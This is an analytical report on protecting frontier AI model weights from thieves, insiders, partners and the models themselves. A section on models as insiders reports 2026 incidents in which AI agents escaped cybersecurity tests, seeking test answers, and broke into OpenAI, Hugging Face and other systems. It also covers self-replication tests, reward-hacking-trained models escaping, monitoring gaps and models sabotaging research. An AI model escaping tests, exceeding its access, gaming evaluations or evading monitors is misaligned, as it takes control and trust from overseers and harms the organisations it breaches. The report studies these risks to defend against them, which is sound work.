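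Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, from May 2025, describes outflow limits as one of more than 100 security controls and calls the first version preliminary. RAND's experts had argued heatedly about the idea the year before. Some thought it was an extremely useful way to prevent theft with little effect on legitimate use, while others thought it was ineffective and very disruptive. The limits also don't stop someone from walking out with a drive, so RAND's SL4 also bans devices near the weights.

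### The SL3 standard and the work on SL5

RAND presented its 2024 levels as guidance for security teams and said they were not a complete standard. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on August 25, 2026, sets out 262 controls for SL3, adapted from a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The controls address 31 attack vectors that are highly feasible for organised criminals and insiders. RAND thinks a company could introduce the controls in stages within six to twelve months.

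That estimate is encouraging, but RAND made a similar one in May 2024. It listed measures that frontier companies should take first, such as centralising the weights, giving fewer people access and hiring outsiders to test the system by attacking it. RAND considered all of them feasible within a year, but companies had not widely adopted any. Most of these measures belong to SL3 or below. If companies still have not reached SL3 more than two years later, a lack of technology is probably not the main obstacle.

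Some of what SL5 requires does not exist yet, and RAND said in 2024 that no company could achieve it at the time. RAND left out measures that would need new scientific research, but engineers would still have to develop several of those it included, and companies would probably need help from the national security services.

Thiergart leads the SL5 Task Force with Phil Reiner, who heads IST, a security think tank. In May 2025 the group had about 40 members from across the industry and wanted to give American AI companies the option of deploying SL5 within three years. Thiergart described the goal as "optionality" because a company might not want to run everything at that level. The group aims to make systems radically simpler, since every extra component gives an attacker another place to look for a flaw.

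Many problems were still unsolved at the time of Thiergart's talk. She did not know whether a company could serve customers at all under SL5. She also thought the methods governments use for secret programmes would suit AI companies poorly. Many of the companies' engineers are foreign citizens, security clearances take too long, and there is no time to bring the whole supply chain to the United States. The task force therefore has to find other measures to compensate.

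Thiergart thinks SL5 would be worth having even if Chinese companies caught up and had nothing left to steal. Once AI does much of the research on AI, two rivals at the same level would each have a strong reason to sabotage the other, because a few weeks of lost work might decide which of them got ahead. A network that keeps thieves out would also keep out many saboteurs. This argument depends on research speeding up as much as she expects.

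### Where the companies stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters story in Daily Sabah. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

Others spoke to the newspaper on the record, including Brianna Rosen, a former official at the White House National Security Council who has studied the companies' security. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes her as saying that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and reports her view that this was far below what protection against China would take. Rosen's statement is better evidence than an anonymous rating, because readers know who made it and why she might know. It is unclear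 whether she reached her view independently of the assessments that the newspaper's sources described.

In response, Anthropic said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments, but it did not claim a higher level of protection.

The rating is consistent with Thiergart's May 2025 estimate that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have begun on parts of SL4, while some were much further behind. She based this on her own contacts, since companies do not publish their levels. If her estimate and the newspaper's are both about right, the two leading companies have gained roughly one level at most in 18 months.

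A company just below SL3 might have nearly all of the 262 controls and lack a few minor ones, or it might have excellent defences against hackers but a weak programme for spotting insider threats. RAND warns that strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another. The published accounts do not list the controls the companies lacked.

According to rud.is, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its ASL-3 protections cover cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that string together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer's protections currently cover those last two groups. There is little reason to doubt what the company said about itself, since the admission goes against its own interest. Its claim about competitors is less certain because it cannot inspect their systems.

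ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are different standards. Anthropic defined ASL-3 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. According to the passage quoted in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Anthropic should be "highly protected" against most attempts by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. But Anthropic commits only to reducing "basic insider risk", whereas SL3 makes no such exception for a skilled employee acting alone. Anthropic could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3, so its August statement and the newspaper's report could both be true.

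The post disputes that Anthropic meets even the ASL-3 standard, because it also has to rely on the security of the firms that host its models. When Anthropic adopted the standard in 2025, it wrote that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

The August report lists ten security controls, including limits on data outflow, approval by two people before anyone gets access to the weights, and a fresh login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but redacted the caveats without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot judge how complete the protection is. Anthropic also expects protecting the weights to get harder. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, and its models are improving faster than its defences, with better models attracting more capable thieves.

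thezvi thought it unacceptable to leave states out of scope when the company holds the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic does plan what it calls "moonshot" research into protection against the best-resourced attackers. It intends to complete significant projects of this kind before its models pass a threshold for automating AI research. thezvi was not convinced that this would be enough, partly because theft is only one of the dangers he sees in such models.

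Less is public about other developers. The Ukrainian news site Babel summarized a 2025 Financial Times article about security at OpenAI. According to the summary, the company had moved much of its technology to offline computers and required fingerprint scans for some rooms. To protect its weights, it blocked all internet connections that it had not specifically approved. OpenAI had been tightening its rules since 2024 and moved faster after DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. These measures appear at various levels of RAND's scale, and a list of them does not show how thoroughly OpenAI applies them.

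Google, Meta and xAI have no comparable public rating. Thiergart said that most people regard Google as a leader in security, but she also mentioned a Google engineer who had left with more than 500 documents about chip design. Neither point is much evidence of how Google stores its weights. Chinese developers such as Z.ai publish their weights, so they only have to guard them until release.

### Known thefts and unknown ones

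Bengio and colleagues wrote in the second *International AI Safety Report* that they knew of no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. The leaks of Meta's Llama and Mistral's model are compatible with this if theft means breaking through a company's defences, because both models appear to have leaked through people who had received the weights with permission. Mistral's case is closer to theft because the company had not offered that model to everyone. It would count as theft under a broader definition that treats a customer who passes on the weights as a dishonest insider.

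The incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 involved access to models but no stolen weights. In one, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a platform to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks but did not let them copy the model. The Next Web reports that Anthropic learned of this in April from an outside tip. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes, but by then the route had been open for several weeks.

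Thieves have taken other valuable things from technology companies. Microsoft confirmed in 2022 that the Lapsus$ group had stolen some of its source code, and in an earlier attack, Operation Aurora, hackers took trade secrets from Google and other American companies. Weights are larger than source code and fewer people handle them, which may partly explain the difference. It may also be that the companies have not noticed a theft, or have noticed one and kept quiet.

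How much the silence proves depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Let *p* be the chance that a theft has happened, as someone would have estimated it before looking at the record, and *d* the chance that a theft would be public by now. If nothing is public, the chance that a theft has happened is

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*).

Suppose *p* is 30%. For a criminal gang that wants to sell or publish the weights, *d* might be 90%, and the silence lowers the estimate from 30% to about 4%. An intelligence service would keep the model to itself, so *d* might be only 20%, and the silence lowers the estimate only to about 26%. These inputs are invented, but the contrast between the two cases would hold under most reasonable changes to them.

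RAND's evidence supports a low *d* for states. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and frontier models worth stealing have not existed for much longer than that. The contractors' case also supports a low *d*, since Anthropic did not discover that misuse by itself. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals have not stolen and spread a frontier model, but weak evidence that no state has copied one.

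### Can a company keep out a state?

RAND's experts disagreed about this more than almost anything else. At one extreme, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker. At the other, some claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

Past breaches support the pessimists' view. RAND lists American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. States also work on a scale that no company can match. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a director of the FBI implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers.

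RAND's conclusion was narrower than the pessimists' claim. It believed in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It did not rule out that a company could do so with isolated networks, purpose-built hardware and government help. Rosen similarly said that the companies would need access to secret threat assessments and specialised expertise. Gekker and colleagues also conclude that these threats exceed what any single company can handle.

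Thiergart took a middle position. She was unsure whether companies would reach SL5 in time but had no doubt that they could make attacks "a lot more expensive". That would often be enough, because even the strongest states have to choose their targets. If SL4 stops the operations that a state can run more than 100 times a year, the state has to use one of its few top-priority operations to get the weights. It might do that for the best model in the world, but probably not for the fourth best. Several weaker states could not run such an operation at all.

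Money is a poor measure of what a state risks in an attack. RAND points out that a state has usually developed its tools already, so using them again costs little. But each use risks exposing them. If the defender catches the attack, it can study the tool and help others block it, and the state loses a method it wanted for other targets. A company that monitors its systems closely therefore makes an attack riskier for the state, even if those systems are no harder to break into.

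Security also only has to last as long as the model is worth stealing. Suppose a developer has seven months before a comparable open-weight model appears, and a state needs three and a half months to prepare and carry out an attack, so it can try twice. If each attempt has an 80% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96%. If better security lowers the chance per attempt to 20%, the total falls to 36%, and the weights will probably not be stolen before they lose most of their value.

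This calculation assumes that the attacker starts over for each new model. An intruder who stays hidden inside may be able to copy every model as soon as training ends, so the developer would never get its seven months. SL3 includes frequent searches for signs of intruders, which would make a long stay harder, but patient intruders are still difficult to find, as the intrusions that lasted for years show.

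A government can also deter theft by punishing it afterwards, through sanctions or retaliation. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues surveyed ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important priority. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies, and they disclose that several of their recommendations could expand that market. This conflict of interest matters less for deterrence than for the proposal to set standards for such testing, which ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Deterrence is limited because a government can punish a theft only if it knows about it and is sure who was responsible.

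Making a model harder to steal is least likely to be enough when stealing it would be one of a leading state's few top priorities. Aschenbrenner and Thiergart both expect models that can automate AI research to be such a priority. A developer of such a model would need something close to SL5, and parts of SL5, such as data centres designed around isolated networks, could take years to build. RAND therefore advises companies that will soon need a high level of security to start on that level's slowest measures while they finish the lower levels.

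## Insiders, and models that act against their developer

A state that can't break into a company's network can try to recruit someone who works there. Insiders are hard to stop because the company has to give engineers access to the systems that hold a model so they can train, test and repair it. The company can only limit how much harm one engineer could do alone.

### What one person can do alone

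The usual defences are to authorise few people, require a second person's approval for sensitive actions, record what everyone does, and vet staff. An invented example shows why small groups and joint approval work well together. Suppose that each person with access to the weights has a 0.5% chance, in a given year, of being willing to steal them. If 200 people have access and any of them can copy the file alone, the chance that at least one is willing is

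1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With 20 people, the chance that at least one is willing to steal the model is 9.5%. If copying it takes two people, at least two must be willing, and the chance of that is 26% in the group of 200 and 0.4% in the group of 20. Real risks would be higher, because busy colleagues approve requests without reading them, and a spy agency that has recruited one person can try to recruit another.

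Records help a company notice a theft and find out who was responsible, but they don't prevent it. Aviv Nahum, whose startup sells tools for detecting insider risk, points out in Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* that companies vet people and then trust them, so they can miss a threat that develops later.

A company can also give its staff more access than they need. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, where anyone with access could see the details of projects unrelated to their own work. In July 2026, three outside researchers broke into employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached that repository, so the broad access also helped outsiders. OpenAI says the repository does not contain model weights and that it keeps much of its most sensitive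 work elsewhere under strict controls.

Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called protecting against every insider a "near impossible task" in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024). That is probably true for ideas and documents, but less clearly so for weights, since far fewer people need to handle them.

### What Linwei Ding took

In the best-documented case involving a human insider, the former Google engineer Linwei Ding took documents about computing infrastructure. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer.

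The trade secrets covered:

- Google's custom AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and the systems built around them
- its systems of graphics processors
- the software that lets the chips communicate and that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer
- a custom network card, the SmartNIC

The list includes no model weights. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

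A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts because he found insufficient evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The theft convictions stand. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that on September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison. Ding is appealing. In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

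Vetting Ding when he was hired would probably not have helped. He joined Google in 2019 and began copying files three years later, at about the time he was discussing a senior job with a Chinese startup. Entry records could also mislead. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said Ding had an intern use his Google badge so that he would appear to be at the office while he was in China.

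Limits on outgoing data would not have helped either. As plain text, 2,000 pages take up perhaps 6 megabytes, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights are more than 100,000 times that size. The case is therefore good evidence that a trusted employee can take a company's know-how, but much weaker evidence about the theft of weights.

### Guarding staff against recruitment

OpenAI now trains its staff to expect approaches from spies. In one training scenario, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and asks about work. The company also warns staff about seduction and tells them not to wear its logo outside the office. It tells them to wipe their whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners. Mint reports that Anthropic and Google give similar warnings.

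In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The Indian Express reports that he often spoke with a member of the Saudi royal family who had wanted him to join an AI startup in Saudi Arabia. His lawyer said the allegations were out of character and pointed out that prosecutors had charged him only under a recording law, not with stealing secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

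Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs*, summarises a Financial Times report on security measures at AI companies. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, put a former FBI official in charge of corporate security and divided its offices into areas with different access rules. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for jobs that include monitoring its own staff for signs of risk. It told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more such applications. Meta's superintelligence laboratory is in a building that other employees cannot enter.

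These measures show that the companies take recruitment seriously, but not whether they have caught anyone trying to steal the weights. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were already inside the two companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* gives no evidence for the figure, so his claim is better read as an informed suspicion than as a finding.

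Insider controls also affect employees who are not spies. On October 1, OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling confidential information. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI confirma la salida de tres trabajadores* (2026). OpenAI did not say what the information was, so outsiders cannot tell whether the alleged disclosure endangered anyone or warned them of a danger.

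### When the insider is a model

Like an employee, a model that works as an agent inside its developer's company has accounts and permissions, and it can often read the code. In August 2026, Anthropic listed its own models "hacking out" of its systems as a risk alongside the theft of weights. The same security measures help protect against both. Since April, the company has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and has set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

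News reports of an "escaped" model can refer to different events. The model may have misused its tools, doing something unauthorised with access its developer gave it, such as deleting files it was only supposed to read. Or it may have escaped from a test environment, reaching computers outside the area set aside for the test. In both cases, the weights are still on the developer's machines, and the developer can stop the model by shutting down the program that runs it.

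After a model exfiltrates itself, shutting down the original is not enough, because the copy can keep running elsewhere. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* treats this as a possible further step after an escape. It also describes how a malicious employee could use a well-behaved model to hand the model's weights to a foreign government.

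### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model comparable in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers to the test.

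Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and credentials for several internal systems. At Hugging Face, they reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The Record reports that Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

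OpenAI's later review found that an experimental agent had also entered an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on June 18. Infobae reports that the agent obtained internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and that OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed individual medical records.

Infobae's list of what the agents reached does not include model weights. That is mildly reassuring, but weights may still have moved, because administrator access could have brought the agents closer to them. By the definitions above, the known facts amount to an escape and a series of break-ins, not self-exfiltration.

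On July 30, Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins by Claude models that began in an outside company's test environment. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic says that its own security played no part, since the models were already online by mistake and did not have to break out of anything. The weights were probably out of reach too, because Anthropic's rules for evaluators assume that a test environment sends requests to the model over an API, and such an environment does not contain the weights.

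The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and Anthropic did not notice it for about three months. In a letter to the company, US congressman Casar (2026) complained that it had not said which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. That information would help show how close a misbehaving model could get to the weights.

### Could a model copy itself and keep running?

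A model that copied its own weights would also have to get a computer able to run them, pay for that computer, and keep the copy running. In April 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups that tests these skills separately.

AISI concluded that none of the five models it tested posed a credible threat of self-replication. The models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out past simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up a copy that would last. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on nine when AISI used only the hardest versions.

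Those scores are generous, because AISI counted a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten would score 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. If self-replication took four such steps in a row, with one try at each, the model would succeed about once in 10,000 runs. A model that could safely retry each step would do much better, but each failed attempt gives defenders a chance to detect it.

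The results are also old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is far weaker than the models of 2026, so AISI's conclusion about the threat cannot be applied to them. Good scores also don't show that a model would try to copy itself without being told to, since AISI instructed the models to do the tasks.

### How far the comparison holds

Background checks on employees look at things like debts, relatives and previous employers. A model has none of these, but its developer can examine its training, which is in some ways a better record than any employer has of a person. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the models Anthropic had released did not misbehave to the same degree. This suggests that checking training environments can partly serve as a background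 check. However, Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about bad environments.

A developer can also run the same test on a model thousands of times, which no employer could do with an engineer. But a model that can tell a test from real work may behave well only in the test.

A model is more dangerous than one employee because many copies of it can run at once. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the July incident involved about 1,200 OpenAI agents, some 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. Rare behaviour also becomes likely when a company runs a model often enough. Anthropic found its three incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs, a rate of about one in 47,000. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 21 incidents. Ordinary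 office work should produce fewer, because these were hacking tests without the usual safeguards.

Requiring two approvals also gives less protection when both come from copies of the same model. If two employees each independently have a 1% chance of being dishonest, the chance that both are is 0.01%. Two copies of a model have the same weights and are likely to share the same faults, so if each has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that both do could be close to 1%. A person or a quite different model would be a better check on a copy's request.

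Developers can record everything a model does, and often the reasoning it writes before acting. This is their greatest advantage over companies that monitor human staff, but it only helps if someone acts on the records. An OpenAI team saw models reaching the internet in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the tests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the evaluations had run. If a company reviews a random 5% of transcripts and three contain an escape, the chance of seeing at least one escape is 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%.

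Both companies have since extended their monitoring. Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a suspected escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring all internal uses in which models have tools, and training models without live internet access. Software can inspect each of a model's actions before allowing it, which no employer could do for an engineer.

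Protections designed for thieves differ a good deal in how well they would contain a model:

| Protection | Effect on a human thief | Effect on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Few accounts that can read the weights | Leaves fewer people to recruit | Works as well, if the company also limits automated accounts |
| Limits on the volume of outgoing data | Slow down copying over a network | Slow down self-exfiltration, but not a break-in elsewhere, which needs little data |
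| No connection to outside networks | Stops remote copying, but not someone carrying out a drive | Prevents escape to the internet and self-exfiltration for as long as the isolation holds |
| Hardware that hides the weights from administrators | Stops an administrator from reading them | Does the same, but leaves other systems open to misuse |
| Approval by a second person | Forces the thief to deceive or recruit a colleague | Works if the approver is a person who understands the request |
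| Background checks, guards and bans on devices | Deter some thieves and catch others | Do nothing directly, though they may stop a person from helping the model |

None of these protections would stop a model from doing its assigned work badly on purpose. Transformer points out that a model writing research code could falsify results or steer researchers toward dead ends without exceeding its permissions. A company could detect this sabotage only by checking the work itself, which gets harder as models write more of the code.

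Companies also use models to monitor security. After the July incident, Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reported that AI systems at OpenAI sort almost all initial security alerts before human analysts see them. People still make the high-impact decisions, but they may never see an alert that the software wrongly dismisses. If the sorting software runs on the same model that set off the alert, the company is relying on that model to flag its own possible misconduct.

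## What happens to security when other organisations host or handle the model

A developer can choose which employees can access a model's weights and monitor what they do. It has much less control over people at other companies, several of which usually host or handle a frontier model. Cloud companies own the machines that run it. Contractors talk to it and rate its answers to provide data for further training. Outside evaluators test it for dangerous abilities, and some customers start building on it before its public release.

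### What each partner can reach

| Partner | What it can reach | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company that hosts the model | The machines that hold and run the weights | Theft of the weights |
| Evaluator testing for dangerous abilities | Use of the model, often with fewer safeguards | Misuse, or harm done by the model during a test |
| Contractor that rates answers | Use of the model on a special platform, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Misuse, distillation |
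| Customer with early or restricted access | Use of a model that the public can't get | Shared accounts, misuse, distillation |

Of these partners, only the cloud company normally handles the weights. Its chips have to load the model to answer requests, so every data centre that serves the model holds a copy.

Evaluators often need a version with fewer safeguards, because a classifier that blocks every dangerous question would hide what the model can do. In the hacking tests that led to the three break-ins by Claude models, Anthropic ran the models without its usual classifiers and monitoring. The models kept their safety training, and the tests ran on separate machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems. Someone who can query a version with fewer safeguards can get answers that an ordinary customer can't, but would still have to break into Anthropic to copy the model.

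When a developer removes safeguards for a partner, it has to rely on knowing who the partner is. The public log of changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy records that in 2024 the company planned to judge how trustworthy a partner was, and how beneficial its purpose was, before loosening safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). That is sensible, but the vetting has to be good, because little else prevents the partner's staff from using the model's full abilities.

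According to *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a small set of outside customers had access to Claude Mythos through a limited research programme before Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026.

### How the risk grows with each partner

Suppose that each partner has a 2% chance per year of a compromise, meaning that somebody gets access through it that the developer did not approve. If the partners' failures are independent, the chance of at least one compromise among *n* partners is

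1 − 0.98ⁿ.

That comes to 9.6% for five partners, 33% for twenty and 64% for fifty. Fifty is realistic even for a restricted model. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 outside launch partners and about 40 other organisations.

The 2% figure is invented, and real partners' risks differ. If nineteen partners have a 1% risk each and the twentieth has a 15% risk, the total risk is 30%. Dropping the twentieth lowers it to 17%, so finding the weakest partner can help more than slightly improving all the others.

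Real failures are not independent either. Many partners use the same software, and one flaw in it can expose all of them. If a single shared flaw accounted for the whole 2%, the chance of any compromise among fifty partners would be only 2%, but a compromise would affect all fifty. But attackers can make at least one success more likely than the formula predicts, because a group that fails at one partner can try the next. What they learn from one company may also help them at another.

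Most of these compromises would not result in stolen weights. If only three of the fifty partners host the model, the chance that at least one of those three is compromised is 5.9%. The intruder would still have to get from the host's ordinary systems to the weights. At the other 47, an intruder could use the model only until the developer noticed and cut off access.

### Mythos Preview and the Discord group

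Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. On April 21, two weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private channel on the chat service Discord had been using the model since the first day. The channel's members collect information about unreleased AI models. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

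According to Bloomberg's account, relayed by The Next Web, a group of users guessed the web address of Anthropic's Mythos model from the pattern Anthropic used for its other models, and got at least part of their access through someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, adds that the group knew about Anthropic's practices from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training startup. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks, and it described its motive as curiosity.

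Anthropic's August risk report describes contractors at data-labelling firms who obtained an API key and used models outside their assigned work. The Next Web and rud.is both summarise the report, but neither connects this incident to the Discord group. The incident probably involved the same group, since the model, the month and the kind of partner all match. The length of time also matches, as Anthropic says Mythos Preview was accessible for roughly two weeks, and Bloomberg's story came 14 days after the announcement.

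| | Press accounts, April | Anthropic's report, August |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A Discord group, one of them a contractor's employee | A few contractors at data-labelling firms |
| How | They guessed the model's address | They used a flaw in a platform to get an API key |
| How long | From April 7, and still continuing on April 23 | Several weeks, with Mythos Preview in reach for about two |
| How Anthropic found out | Not stated | An outside tip |
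| What they took | Use of the model | Use of the model, but no weights or customer data |

The two explanations of how the group got in are compatible. Software needs an address to send a request and a key for the server to accept it, so guessing the address correctly would probably have been useless without a key. The accounts of timing are harder to reconcile. Anthropic says it contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it, and it was already answering Bloomberg's questions by April 21. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote two days later that the group still had access, but he was repeating Bloomberg's story, which may have been out of date by then.

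According to the August report, the copy of Mythos Preview that the contractors reached was running without the classifiers that block requests about biological weapons. This makes the incident worse than the April stories suggested, because an outsider who took over an ordinary customer's account would normally still have faced those classifiers.

How much harm the access did depends on what people asked the model. thezvi notes that Anthropic reviewed the logs. He considers help with biological weapons unlikely and would worry far more about distillation. According to rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it involves roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and makes the copying model measurably better at high-risk tasks. Collecting 10,000 transcripts in two weeks would take about 700 a day, which a simple program with a working key could do.

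David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. Even if each of 3,000 people has only a 0.1% chance of sharing their access or losing their password, the chance that at least one does is 95%. But the press and Anthropic both traced this leak to a contractor, not to one of the companies that Anthropic had chosen to receive the model, so choosing those companies more carefully would not have prevented it.

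Lindner also concluded that if a group of hobbyists on Discord could get in, China must have done so too. This is a guess. A state has better hackers than the hobbyists, but their group had a member who worked at the right company, and Lindner gave no evidence that a state had found a similar route.

### The contractors' conversations

A larger problem was that Claude ran for eleven months without its biological classifiers on the platforms where contractors rated answers. The cause was a setting Anthropic had meant only for internal use. According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 contractors had about 133 million exchanges with the models in that time, and most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations instead of only scoring fixed answers.

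Anthropic now says that many of the firms that employed and vetted these people could not have screened out even the less capable weapon-makers it worries about (individuals or small groups with limited resources). It adds that before April 2026, such a person could probably have got a job at one of these firms, and that a job in red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses) would have been enough.

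After Anthropic found the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming by contractors. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clear misuse, though a few conversations could have had either harmless or harmful uses.

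This is good evidence that ordinary raters did not abuse the gap, but weaker evidence about the red-teamers. Their job was to ask dangerous questions, so real misuse would have looked like normal work. If five of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had come from somebody with bad intentions, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about 66% of the time. Reading the other 348 would have been a modest task for a company of Anthropic's size.

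Anthropic also argues that the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and building a weapon would take repeated help over weeks. But someone could get repeated help through many short conversations. The average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges, or eight a day for eleven months. A few dozen dangerous questions spread over that period would not have stood out by volume, and there was no log of flagged requests that could have revealed them.

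The gap also affected Anthropic's public account of its own safety. In February, while the classifiers were still off, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping small groups make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It had not considered the contractors' platforms, and has since raised the rating to "low". It also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

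The contractors' employers and Anthropic share the blame for this failure. The employers screened people poorly, but Anthropic had chosen those firms, switched off the classifiers by mistake, and left the platforms out of its risk assessment.

### What the ASL-3 standard covers

Contractors can misuse a model, but a cloud host might be able to steal it. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, in the version that applied from May 2025, is the clearest public promise about who should be unable to steal a model. It led to a dispute about whether that group includes cloud hosts.

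The standard covered criminals, terrorists and corporate espionage teams. It left out both states that specifically target the company and about ten other groups with the resources of a state. Anthropic reasoned that testing should confirm that the model would add little to the harm these attackers could already do.

Anthropic promised strong controls against "basic" insiders, who cannot get access to the systems that process weights, but not against "sophisticated" insiders, who have standing access to those systems or can request temporary access. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends on access, not skill, so it includes a junior engineer with the right login.

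The exclusion used to be narrower. Until May 14, 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so it arguably covered an engineer who stole the weights for money. Anthropic then excluded all sophisticated insiders and everyone working for a state, and called the change a minor revision. It first used the ASL-3 protections that month. The timing suggests Anthropic may have doubted it could meet the old wording, though nobody has shown it would have failed.

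The change affects the risk from outside criminals as well as from disloyal employees. One commenter in the later dispute pointed out that criminals often get in by hacking an insider and using that person's access. A company with few defences against its own engineers will also have few against a gang that has taken over an engineer's account.

### The dispute over cloud hosts

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. His case against Anthropic has four steps:

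1. Anthropic promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. All three offer Claude in many regions, so copies of the weights are probably in many of their ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at one of them could give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access to those machines, for example by having someone alter the entry logs.
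4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights from a running machine.

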